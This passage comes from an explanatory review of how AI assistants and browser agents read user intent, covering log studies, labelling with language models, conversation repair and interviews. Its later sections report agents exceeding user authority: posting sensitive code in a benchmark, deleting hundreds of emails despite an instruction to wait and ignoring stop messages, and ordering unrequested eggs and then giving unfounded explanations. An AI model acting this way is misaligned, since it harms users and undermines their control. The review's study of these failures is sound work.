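| Search time | 2.75 minutes | 3.57 minutes | 2.91 minutes |

Chat alone did worst, though its shortfall in value was statistically significant only against the group with both. People who wanted a particular artist or team did as well with chat as with anything else. Most of the losses were among people who were just looking for something good to do. Without a menu, they asked for what they imagined the catalogue contained, and often searched too narrowly or for things that weren't there. Leung and Urminsky found something similar with beliefs. Newer models did no better than an old one, but this is weak evidence about their ability to read intent, because all of them received the same search results and differed only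 in how they wrote the reply.

Because these participants had their own goals, Allu and Kagan couldn't mark an answer right or wrong. Instead, they measured how much people liked the event they chose. Someone who came looking for a small jazz club but chose a musical would count as a success if they then turned down $45 for the ticket.

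## What usage logs show about intent and repair

In most of those experiments, the researchers chose what people searched for. Usage logs record people pursuing their own goals, in far larger numbers, but nobody writes those goals down. A log of the walker's evening might contain only this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:02:10 | User types "best time to visit Georgia" |
| 19:02:16 | Assistant recommends May or September, when Tbilisi is mild |
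| 19:03:40 | User scrolls to the end of the reply |
| | No further activity |

Some logs are more detailed. To predict whether people were satisfied with AI summaries in search results, *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) uses how long the summary was on screen, which results people looked at and clicked, and what they typed next. These logs only record what people did, so researchers who want to know what people were trying to achieve have to add labels afterwards, which they now usually do with a language model.

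### Labelling intent after the fact

*Using Large Language Models to Generate, Validate, and Apply User Intent Taxonomies* (Shah, White and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for classifying user intent, developed with logs from Microsoft's Bing. GPT-4 read 1,000 conversations with Bing Chat and proposed categories of intent, with descriptions and examples. Two researchers merged three versions of its list into five categories: information retrieval, problem solving, learning, content creation and leisure. Human annotators tested the categories, the researchers revised the definitions, and GPT-4 then labelled new conversations.

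People are involved to prevent what Shah and colleagues call a feedback loop. If one model creates the categories, applies them and checks the fit, a good result may show only that the model's judgments are consistent with each other. For example, if the model doesn't include reassurance among the things people want from a search, it will file anxious questions under information retrieval and then report that its categories cover every question.

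In the human check, two annotators gave the same label to only 3 of the first 10 conversation segments and 4 of the next 10. One difficulty was that requests like "Does the state of Washington have income tax?" could be a simple search for a fact or part of learning about a subject. After GPT-4 added examples of what did not belong in each category, the annotators disagreed on only 20% of segments.

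Two people labelling 124 new conversations had a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shah and colleagues report a kappa of 0.72 between GPT-4 and the majority of three people, although the value calculated from their table of labels is about 0.66. Agreement between five runs of GPT-4 was higher, at 0.85.

In the most common disagreement, people labelled 12 conversations as learning and GPT-4 labelled them as information retrieval. The annotators explained that they had been thinking about what the users might do with the information. Shah and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's labels were better because it was consistent and didn't speculate. But a model can be consistently wrong, and they acknowledge that nobody could ask the users. Their rule against speculation also excludes the reason the person was asking, which Taylor's librarians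 most wanted to know.

Shah and colleagues then used the method to compare search with chat. They had GPT-4 draw up a new list of intents, with requests for advice in place of problem solving, and label 1,956 search queries and 15,031 chat requests from people who used both. After adjusting for the difference in volume, they found that people looked for information and advice about equally in each, while creating, learning and leisure were much more common in chat. The result for learning may partly reflect how people phrase things, because Shah and colleagues labelled each request separately. Someone learning about the Caucasus through a search engine might type ten short queries that each look like a search for a fact.

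GPT-4 put none of these 16,987 requests under "Other", which Shah and colleagues take as a sign that the categories cover everything. This is weak evidence, since GPT-4 drew up the categories itself. Two open models, Mistral and Hermes, mostly arrived at the same categories as GPT-4 when given the earlier conversations, which is more reassuring, though different models can miss the same things.

Later projects vary in how much of the work people do. For *Search Arena* (2025), a study of language models that search the web, annotators wrote the categories and tested them on 100 prompts before GPT-4.1 labelled the rest. Microsoft's *TnT-LLM* has models both create and assign the labels, with minimal human effort. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, combined categories generated in this way with a list from product managers. A model then labelled one message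 from each conversation, using three others for context because a message like "give me 10 more" is unclear on its own.

### Who repairs the conversation

A category such as "learning" doesn't show whether the assistant understood the request, but what the person types next can provide some evidence. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studies how people and assistants establish that they understand each other, which linguists call grounding. Horvitz, who designed LookOut's thresholds for asking and acting, is a co-author.

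They used three sets of conversations in English. WildChat contains real conversations with OpenAI's models, from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. Bing Chat's logs come from a commercial service with millions of users. In MultiWOZ, both sides are people, one of whom plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn, using categories that included these:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
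|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Asking what the other side meant, or clearing up a possible misunderstanding | "Do you mean the country?" |
| Follow-up | Asking for something more, building on what came before | "Which of those months is cheaper?" |
| Repair | Correcting a misunderstanding | "I meant the country, not the state." |
| Reformulation | Making the same request in other words | "When should I go to Georgia?" |
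| Restart | Repeating or correcting an earlier request in a new session within 30 minutes | The walker opens a new chat and tries again |
| Overresponse | Giving more than the other side reasonably asked for | A month-by-month guide to every region |

To check the labels, three of the researchers annotated ten conversations from each dataset. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.71 after discussion, and GPT-4o-mini's average F1 against their final labels was 0.75. At first the researchers disagreed mostly about whether something was a clarification or a follow-up, so the counts for these two labels are less certain than they look.

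| Share of turns | Assistant is a language model | Assistant is a person |
|---|---|---|
| User repairs or reformulates | 23% | 7% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant overresponds | 45% | 5% |

The 23% combines 18% for repairs and 5% for reformulations. Those two figures may be swapped, because Shaikh and colleagues also say that restarts, which occur in 10.7% of WildChat sessions, are more common than repairs.

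Shaikh and colleagues found that language models were three times less likely than their own users to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to ask a follow-up. People who played the assistant clarified no more often than the models, at 2%. They may have had less need to, since their users rarely had to correct them, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that differences between the datasets make direct comparison difficult. The better evidence that models ask too little is how often their users have to repair the conversation afterwards.

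The finding on follow-ups is stronger. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the language models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. A person playing a travel agent will ask which day you want to leave, while the models tended to write a longer answer instead.

### Does early trouble cause later trouble?

Trouble early in a conversation predicts more trouble later. In WildChat, the first turn showed trouble, such as a repair or reformulation, in 12% of conversations. When it did, the next turn also showed trouble 30% of the time. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. Conversations that started well also tended to continue well.

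Shaikh and colleagues say that failures compound, but trouble may follow trouble simply because some requests are harder than others. Suppose 30% of conversations are hard, users signal trouble in 35% of turns in those and 2% of turns in the rest, and one failure never makes another more likely. The overall chance of trouble in a turn is then about 12%, and the chance after a troubled turn is about 31%. These rates almost exactly match those in WildChat. An assistant that gets a correction should still take extra care, because it is probably in a hard conversation. But the figures don't show that preventing the first misunderstanding would prevent the rest.

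They also trained a small model to predict trouble from a user's message alone, before any reply. It scored 0.61 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.51 when given a few examples. So the wording of a request gives only a little warning of trouble.

Shaikh and colleagues used these predictions to build a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 real requests. Some are very vague, such as "I need to remove a heart". Models from 2024 and early 2025 almost always answered directly when that was appropriate, but when a question was needed, they asked the right kind only 2% of the time. Overall they scored about 23%. Giving Llama 3.1 8B the prediction model's output on whether to ask a question, and which kind, raised its score to 54%.

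That improvement is partly circular, because the researchers kept only requests that their prediction models had classified correctly and chose those with the most confident predictions. A similar model was likely to do well on them. A question also wouldn't help with every troubled request. Someone who typed "Blackburn rovers vs West Bromwich albion prediction" had probably been clear enough about what they wanted, but the assistant lacked up-to-date information about football.

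### What people do before and after they ask

A chat log begins when a person starts typing, so it leaves out anything they read beforehand. *The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) used browsing records from a panel of people in the United States and Britain who had agreed to be recorded. Both authors work at the company Scrunch AI. The records included the times of searches, page visits and messages to assistants, but not the text. Iannelli and Ai ended a session after 30 minutes without activity. For each session that included an assistant, they checked whether other web activity came before or after the assistant was used, and they did the same for the same people's ordinary searches.

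| Other web activity in the session | Around an assistant | Around a search engine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 19.5% |
| Only afterwards | 10.5% | 17.9% |
| Only before | 18.3% | 9.2% |
| On both sides or in between | 37.1% | 53.5% |

People opened other pages more often after a search than before it, but with assistants they did so more often before. They visited other pages before first using the assistant in 45.5% of sessions and after last using it in 38.9%. The pattern was the same the following month and for each of several kinds of website, including shopping and news.

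In about half of the sessions, people had already been searching or reading when they turned to the assistant, and this may affect what they mean. The walker may have just read that snow lasts into June, and ask "what about Armenia?" with that in mind. An assistant without access to the earlier pages has to guess what the question is about. However, we can't tell from the timing whether the pages and the question belonged to the same task, since the walker might have been reading unrelated news.

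The share of assistant sessions with no other web activity depends heavily on how researchers count. When every session counts equally, the share falls from 46.9% to 29.2% if the gap that ends a session increases from 15 minutes to an hour. It also varied by country: it was 50.9% in the United States and 20.7% in Britain. The panel didn't capture assistants' phone apps, and Iannelli and Ai left out AI summaries in search results. They warn that people didn't necessarily get what they needed in sessions without other activity.

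*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) examines how browsing changes when people start using chatbots. In a large panel of American web users, the researchers identified 4,394 people who started using a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024 and used it for at least three weeks in a row. They compared the change in each person's browsing after starting with the change among people who had not yet started. New users visited more distinct websites each week, an increase that lasted several weeks but shrank over time. Their use of search engines rose briefly and then declined, but those estimates are noisy.

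So these people did not just replace the web with a chatbot. They may have started using chatbots because they had taken on something complicated, such as planning a long trip, that would have led them to visit more websites anyway. Gholami and colleagues raise this possibility and don't claim to have isolated the chatbot's effect.

Gholami and colleagues also studied 308 people whose browsers recorded the pages they visited and their conversations in more detail. Among chatbot users, sessions with both a chatbot and a search engine covered an average of 20.8 websites, compared with 17.1 for sessions with only a search engine and about 6 for sessions with only a chatbot. When people moved between the two and didn't go back, 60% of the moves were from search to the chatbot. This fits Iannelli and Ai's finding that people tend to use assistants later. Gholami and colleagues suggest that people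 often finish their task in the chatbot, but the logs would look the same if people gave up there.

Researchers who extended Broder's query types to cover chatbots classified about two-thirds of the conversations they studied as informational and nearly a third as requests to create something. Even within the informational group, people mostly wanted explanations and summaries, and simple factual questions made up only about 4%. Knowing why the person asked would be especially useful for explanations and summaries, because an explanation can fail to meet the person's need in more ways than a simple fact such as a date can.

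### What people delegate to browser agents

Evidence on how people use agents is scarcer, and *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that it comes mainly from American platforms. One of the largest studies, *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), analysed the use of Comet, a browser with a built-in agent made by the AI search company Perplexity. Five of the study's six authors worked at Perplexity and the other at Harvard.

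One study classified all the tasks that a random sample of 100,000 users gave an AI agent between July and October 2025. It counted a request only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as email. Productivity accounted for 36% of requests, learning for 21%, media for 16% and shopping for 10%. The most common single task, at 9%, was help with course exercises.

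The ten most common of the 90 tasks appeared in 55% of requests. Six of the ten involved finding or summarising something, and none was a purchase or a booking. For most of these tasks, a misreading would probably waste time without doing lasting harm. But people also often had the agent edit documents (6.6%) or manage account settings (4.3%), where a misreading could change something they wanted left alone.

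Comet has to infer whether the person wants it to act. One classifier decides when the agent should take control of the browser, using the request, the current page, earlier messages and other information. In internal tests, its precision and recall were both 0.90. This means that about one in ten times it started the agent, the person had not asked for action, and it missed about one in ten requests for action. The rates in everyday use may differ, and many of these mistakes would be harmless, such as opening a page when the person wanted a written answer.

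The classifier also affects the study's own results, since a request entered the data only if the agent acted. Another classifier then sorted the requests by topic and task. To protect privacy, its input was a rewritten description of each person's intent instead of their own words, so any misreading in that description would carry over into the results. On 1,000 test requests, its labels matched the reference labels 89% of the time for topic and 81% for task. That accuracy is enough to show that people use the agent more for coursework than for music, but the study doesn't measure whether the agent did what people wanted.

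*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions that began with nearly identical requests to Perplexity's ordinary search product and to its later agent, Computer. Computer worked by itself for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search, and users' rate of dissatisfaction per request was 55% lower. With Computer, a larger share of follow-up messages checked or extended the work.

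People who make nearly identical requests can still want different things. Someone who gives "best time to visit Georgia" to an agent may want a full itinerary, while someone who types it into a search box may only want to know which month. The lower dissatisfaction is encouraging, but it could partly reflect differences between the people who chose each product.

### What it means when someone leaves

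The walker's log ended after the assistant recommended May or September. That ending fits several stories.

| What happened | What the chat log shows next | Did the assistant misread the person? |
|---|---|---|
| A sightseer got the answer they wanted | Nothing | No |
| A walker saw that the answer left out the mountains, and gave up | Nothing | Yes |
| A walker went to a trail website to check for snow | Nothing | Yes, but they may find what they need |
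| A walker believed the answer and planned a trek for May | Nothing | Yes, and they don't know it |

A wider log might help with the third case by showing the visit to the trail website. But a sightseer might visit the same website out of curiosity, and the walker might check it on a phone the log doesn't cover. In Iannelli and Ai's data, 12% of the assistant sessions with no other web activity were followed by other web activity within an hour, and about half within six hours. Much of that later activity was probably unrelated to the session.

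Researchers call a query abandoned when the user leaves without clicking on anything. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) reports human judgements of 6,904 queries in AI search. Of the abandoned queries, 53.2% had succeeded. Of the queries followed by a click, 6.5% had failed. Counting every abandoned query as a failure would put the failure rate at 27% instead of 18%, and would still miss the failures that followed a click, which were more than a quarter of the total.

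Some systems nevertheless treat leaving as strong evidence. *TRACE* (2026), a method for finding and fixing an agent's mistakes, puts abrupt exits in the same high-confidence group as "thumbs down" clicks. It gives less weight to messages like "I meant...", though these are much better evidence of a misreading. An abrupt exit may be more informative at work, where people have a task to finish, than in a casual search. But the walker's session would have ended just as abruptly if they had found their answer.

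Usage logs can record successful users as having abandoned an assistant. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) describes this happening with a commercial assistant for creative work. Some users moved from the chat to another part of the product and exported their work there, which the system counted as a new session.

Rephrasing is also an unreliable sign that the assistant misread a request. Users of the same creative assistant reformulated 44.4% of the time in chat and 33.1% of the time when browsing a gallery of results. In the gallery, they usually did so because the results were wrong. In chat, they mostly wanted to adjust what the assistant had made, with requests like "make it bluer". Someone who repeats a question about a different country, such as Armenia, isn't correcting the assistant either.

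Logs often contain no later message to interpret. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 cases in which people asked an assistant about buying something. In 49 of them, the person wrote nothing more about it. In the other 18, nobody said whether they had bought anything, though one person rejected the suggested accommodation as too expensive and too far away. People may have bought something without reporting it.

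Whether someone writes again or leaves may be weak evidence of whether the assistant misread them. In an invented example, an assistant answers one request from each of 1,000 people and misreads 100 of them. Of those 100, 30 rephrase, 30 leave annoyed and 40 leave without noticing. Of the 900 it understands, 200 send another message to refine the answer and 700 leave satisfied. The assistant misread 13% of the people who wrote again and 9% of those who left. Both figures are close to the 10% it misread overall, so knowing what someone did next barely changes the odds that they were misread.

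Now suppose the company makes the answers more fluent, so that misreadings are harder to notice. The assistant still misreads 100 people, but only 10 rephrase, 10 leave annoyed and 80 leave without noticing. The number of people who write again falls from 230 to 210, and the number who leave annoyed falls by two-thirds. The company's logs would show an improvement, even though twice as many people would be making plans based on an answer to a question they hadn't asked.

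## Interviews, diaries and incident reports

Researchers can ask someone why they typed "best time to visit Georgia", which a usage log can't show. People can say what they were trying to do, whether an answer helped, and what an agent did that they didn't want. But they may forget, describe events as neater than they were, or not know that anything went wrong.

### People explain their own searches

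Lichtenegger, Urman and Hannák (2025), in *Rethinking Search Intent*, had 82 people look back through their own histories at their last three sessions with a search engine and their last three with a chatbot, for a total of 246 of each. For every session, participants described the information they needed, the situation that prompted the search, the longer-term goal behind it, how they used the tool, and what they did with the result.

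The researchers then tried to sort the sessions into Broder's three types (navigational, informational and transactional) and ran into three problems. Some people had asked a chatbot to carry out a task, which none of the types covers. Some sessions fitted several types, because a person read about something, then looked for a site and did something there. Informational sessions dominated on both kinds of tool, while navigational ones hardly occurred with chatbots.

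The third problem is the least damaging, since a rare type can still be real. But an assistant can infer little about what someone wants from a label that fits most sessions, as the walker's query showed.

Lichtenegger and colleagues propose sorting searches by what the information is for. A knowledge-oriented search is for facts, news or general information. A solution-oriented search is for advice on a problem or decision, and a resource-oriented search is for a particular site, tool, service or action. They also want to record what triggered the search, what the person did with the result, and what broader purpose the search served. They plan to link that purpose to a psychological theory of basic human values.

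The walker and the sightseer both want advice on when to travel, so their searches are both solution-oriented, but they differ on the other parts of the framework. The walker, prompted by a friend's photographs of mountains, will use the answer to choose a week for the high paths. The sightseer, perhaps prompted by a cheap flight, will use it to choose a week of mild weather in Tbilisi.

The new types merge Broder's navigational and transactional types, so finding a guesthouse's website and paying for a room there both count as resource-oriented. This is a drawback for assistants that act on a user's behalf, because they need to distinguish between the two.

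Lichtenegger and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Their method partly addresses the problem of memory, because people had their own words in front of them and couldn't pick only the sessions they remembered best. But a history doesn't show why people wrote what they did, and a walker who ended up booking a city break may sincerely remember having wanted one all along.

### What information-desk staff hear

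Kilian and Elsweiler (2026), in *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions*, interviewed eight women who worked at Munich Airport's information desks, much as Taylor had interviewed librarians. The women, who had more than 120 years of experience between them, described what visitors ask. Kilian and Elsweiler found 720 requests in these interviews and sorted them into 20 main categories by what each visitor needed to get something done.

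One category covers rules, as in "Do I have to go through passport control?" Others cover conditions (such as the weather), available services, recommendations, instructions, and hints for someone stuck halfway.

The same words can belong in different categories. People who phone to ask where the post office is are usually planning a visit and only need the terminal and hall, while people who ask at the counter are about to walk there and need directions. Staff can tell which answer to give from where the person is. An assistant might use the same clue if the walker asked "where is the bus to the mountains?" At home in April, they need to know which city it leaves from, but at the airport in Tbilisi in June, they need to know which door to use.

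Visitors often made a statement instead of asking a question, such as "I missed my flight" or "I want to take my dog with me to Mallorca", and expected the staff to work out what they needed. A typical search query, by contrast, names a topic and leaves out the purpose. The staff also learned when to narrow an answer. One said that a hungry visitor doesn't want the menu of every restaurant in the airport. An assistant can likewise give too much information when it covers every possible meaning of a request.

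The airport categories are better than those of Lichtenegger and colleagues for deciding what an answer should contain. For example, they would separate a question about snow from a request for a recommendation, though both could help solve the walker's problem. But the staff rarely see what visitors do next, and the categories don't record it.

An outside assessor sorted 147 of the requests and agreed closely with the researchers (kappa = 0.84). But the assessor also received a description of the task behind each request, so the agreement shows that the categories are clear to someone who knows the task, whereas an assistant has to infer it.

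The interviews date from 2016 and 2017, and the staff mostly recalled past conversations, though some answered new requests during the interview. The 720 requests are the ones the staff mentioned, so they can't show how often visitors ask each kind of question. Kilian and Elsweiler also left out requests for a service, such as cancelling a hotel reservation. People can now give jobs like that to a browser agent.

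### Asking again after people have acted

Companies often ask people to rate an answer as soon as they have read it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (May 2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues proposed that researchers ask again later, once people have had a chance to use the answer. They built a browser extension called BITE to do this.

BITE detects chatbot conversations on nine topics, including travel, shopping and homework, and asks the user to rate the answer. It then monitors the user's Gmail for an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation. If it finds one, it shows the user the old answer and asks whether they would now rate it differently. It also asks permission to share its record of the sites they visited in between, which it keeps on their computer until then.

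A later judgement can differ from an immediate one because the person has learned something. At first, they can judge only whether an answer is clear, plausible and apparently relevant. In interviews, the participants described three things that changed their minds:

- **Trying the advice.** One person followed a recipe that had looked useful, needed YouTube to understand parts of it, and ended up with less food than expected.
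- **Checking it.** Another confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, and learned from one of them that it had been repealed.
- **Remembering the conversation.** People reconsidered an answer when something reminded them of what they had asked and how they had used the reply.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and the participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours later.

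| Quality rated | Ratings that changed | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Relevance comes closest to measuring whether the assistant understood what the person wanted, and people revised that rating most often, both up and down. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and five independent comparisons would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 23% of the time by chance. The 29 falls in clarity are much weaker evidence than 29 separate opinions would be, because all the ratings came from the same eight people.

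The study also can't show that acting on the answers caused the changes. Gebreegziabher and colleagues had no group that rated answers again after the same delay without a related email. Being asked twice may make people more critical, and one participant said the repeated surveys had made them warier of the chatbot's praise. Hindsight could also make people more critical, since an answer that led to a disappointing meal may seem worse than it was.

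The email trigger would tend to miss short emails about long conversations, and planning a holiday can easily produce both. BITE divides the number of different words that the email and the conversation share by the number that appear in either, and requests a new rating only if the result is above 0.5. Suppose a conversation about Georgia contains 200 different words and a booking confirmation contains 80. Even if all 80 appear in the conversation, the result is only 0.4, so BITE would not request one.

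Timing is a more basic difficulty. When the booking confirmation email arrives, the walker might rate the answer highly a second time, because they may not find snow on the path until months later. Homework, which made up 69% of the recorded conversations, gives quicker feedback than most travel plans.

The later judgement can also be wrong. If the walker has switched to Armenia by then, they may mark the answer about Georgia as irrelevant, even if it was what they wanted at the time. A follow-up should therefore ask whether the goal has changed as well as whether the answer helped.

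### When a browser agent does something else

People have more to complain about when an assistant acts for them. In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied agents that click and type on a person's screen, such as OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Computer Use. They searched Reddit, read 1,850 posts and kept 221 that described or discussed unintended consequences. They then interviewed 14 other people who had used such agents, and grouped the problems by the stage at which each arose.

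| Stage | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Understanding the request and planning | A user asked for a spreadsheet and the agent made a survey |
| Action | Clicking, typing and finding things on the screen | The agent stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage |
| Output | Giving a result that is false or beside the point | The agent invented email addresses |
| Feedback | Noticing mistakes and taking corrections | The agent kept selecting the wrong spreadsheet column |

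Only some of these are misreadings. The agent that made a survey was pursuing the wrong goal, but the one that stopped the recording may have understood its task and clicked the wrong button.

Users often can't tell whether an agent misunderstood their request or failed to carry it out. One person asked for flights on the 19th and 26th, and the agent selected the 18th and 27th. It may have misunderstood the dates or clicked the wrong squares on the calendar. In other cases, agents ordered too much of a product because the user hadn't specified a quantity. One interviewee described results that contained no major errors but were "a bit different from the thing I wanted", a mismatch that other users might not notice.

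Users tried to prevent these problems by writing longer instructions, watching the agent work and requiring confirmation before sensitive steps. Longer instructions only help when users know what to specify, and Belkin argued that people searching for information often don't. One interviewee pointed out that someone ordering milk tea can't be expected to know every option or the shop's name for it.

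Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that unintended consequences typically come from miscommunication between people and agents rather than from factual errors. That may be true, but their study wasn't designed to measure how common each problem is. Some of the Reddit users described things they feared, such as an agent wiping their files, rather than things that had happened. The study is more useful as a list of what can go wrong, at least with the agents people were using by early 2025.

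### Exceeding the user's authority

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina measured how often agents do more than the user authorised. They collected 44 real cases from social media, news reports, research and legal or policy documents. They turned these into 286 tasks in areas such as travel, shopping, office work and healthcare, and ran them on simulated services.

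An "authorization contract" defines the limits of each task. It contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and one or more actions that the instruction doesn't authorise. An agent exceeds its authority if it takes any of those actions, even if no harm follows. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent completes the task by finding the correct fix, but exceeds its authority by also posting some of the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

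The team tested Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to its tools. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, reasoning effort and harness.

| Comparison | First rate | Second rate |
|---|---|---|
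| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% | 19.1% |
| Ordinary pressures or planted malicious instructions | 23.5% | 17.6% |
| Overstepping would do direct harm or would not | 17.9% | 20.8% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing or did not | 14.0% | 21.6% |

The second and third rows compare matched versions of the same tasks, and the difference in the third could be due to chance. An ordinary pressure might be a vague instruction, an old instruction that no longer applies, or a permitted method that takes more steps than a forbidden one. Each of these could affect the walker's agent. If the walker told it to "sort out the guesthouse", it might book one when they wanted only a list.

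The last row suggests that agents should ask more, but it doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping. Agents chose when to ask, and may have asked on tasks where the limits were easier to see. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised action the agent proposed, while a real user might be distracted and say yes.

Zhang, Li and colleagues built every task around a situation meant to lead an agent to exceed its authority, so their results don't support their claim that someone who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. If only one everyday task in 20 were like this and agents never overstepped in the others, the overall rate would be about 1%. On the other hand, the researchers counted only the actions they had listed in advance, so they would have missed any other way an agent overstepped. None of the harnesses they tested was a browser agent.

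The researchers judged what the agents did, not what they took the user to mean, so the 19.2% also doesn't measure how often agents misread goals. An agent that posts on the forum may have misunderstood what it was allowed to do, or it may have obeyed an instruction that someone else planted there.

### Seventy-two eggs

In November 2026, an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs that he hadn't asked for. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Smith had given an AI agent a photo of his shopping list. The agent put four cartons of 18 eggs in his online cart, and Smith checked out.

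This looks like a plain error. Nothing in the report suggests that the agent misunderstood the goal, which was to buy what was on the list, or lost an instruction. A misreading is still possible, for example if the agent concluded from earlier orders that Smith was running out of eggs, but there is no evidence of this.

The agent's explanation doesn't help. It first said that it had no good answer, then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. When Smith replied that the list had no such line, the agent agreed that it had added eggs for no reason. A language model can produce a plausible account of a mistake without any record of what caused it. Records of what the model received and did at each step would be better evidence.

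Smith could also have caught the mistake when he approved the cart, but a confirmation step protects people only if they read what they are confirming.

### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted hundreds of emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

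According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction to wait. It had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was too big for the model's context, the text it can work with at one time. The software therefore compressed the earlier part of the session, and the instruction disappeared. If so, the agent read her correctly at first but later acted on an incomplete version of the request, from which it might well have seemed that she wanted the emails gone.

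Yue wasn't certain of her explanation. She had tried to delete every setting that told the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one. In that case, the agent could have had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes the agent's later reply to her, in which it said it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This reply seems to contradict her explanation, but it is no more reliable than the explanations for the eggs.

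The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop. She sent those messages after the deletions had begun, so losing the original instruction doesn't explain why the agent carried on. It may not have processed the messages until it had finished what it was doing. Either way, an agent that can delete things needs a stop button that doesn't depend on the model understanding a message.

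### What people report and what they remember

The story of Yue's emails changed as people retold it. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent "attempted" to delete emails, while Windows Central reported that it deleted hundreds. By March, a speaker on the main stage of the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona was saying that it had deleted her entire inbox (Fortune, 2026). The database entry dates from nearly four months after the event and lists a single news report, so it gives little indication of how widely the story had spread.

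Stories like this reach the public because they are surprising, and Yue's work on AI safety probably also helped. An ordinary mistake, such as a walker booking the wrong week in Georgia, is unlikely to make the news. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which studies the same database, reports that the incidents in it are not representative, since they come mainly from English-language media. It also finds that such data usually reflect reporting behaviour more than how often things happen.

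*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a count of incidents reflects how many people use a system, how often it harms them, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. In an invented example, agents delete something important 1,000 times and quietly misread a request 50,000 times. If people report one deletion in 100 but only one misreading in 10,000, there will be ten reports of deletions and five of misreadings. Deletions would look twice as common as misreadings, although misreadings happened 50 times as often.

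Reddit gives a broader picture than the news, but has similar problems. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight communities for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect. They found 4,367 posts describing such failures, which they divided into 23 categories. About 4.4% of the posts in a community for Claude users described a failure, compared with 1.2% in a community for people who run models on their own computers. This doesn't show that Claude fails more often, because people may use the two communities to discuss different things, and those who run their own models may delegate fewer tasks to them.

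Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Without prompting, people often forgot kinds of failure that they recognised when the researchers described them. Neither these unprompted memories nor the Reddit posts could be used to estimate reliably how common each failure was. Descriptions help people remember, but they might also lead someone to reinterpret a vague annoyance as the failure described.

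The users thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who considered it plausible but hadn't experienced it. Perhaps experience had taught them what to look for. But anyone who had suffered the failure without noticing would honestly have said they hadn't experienced it, so they would be in the wrong group.
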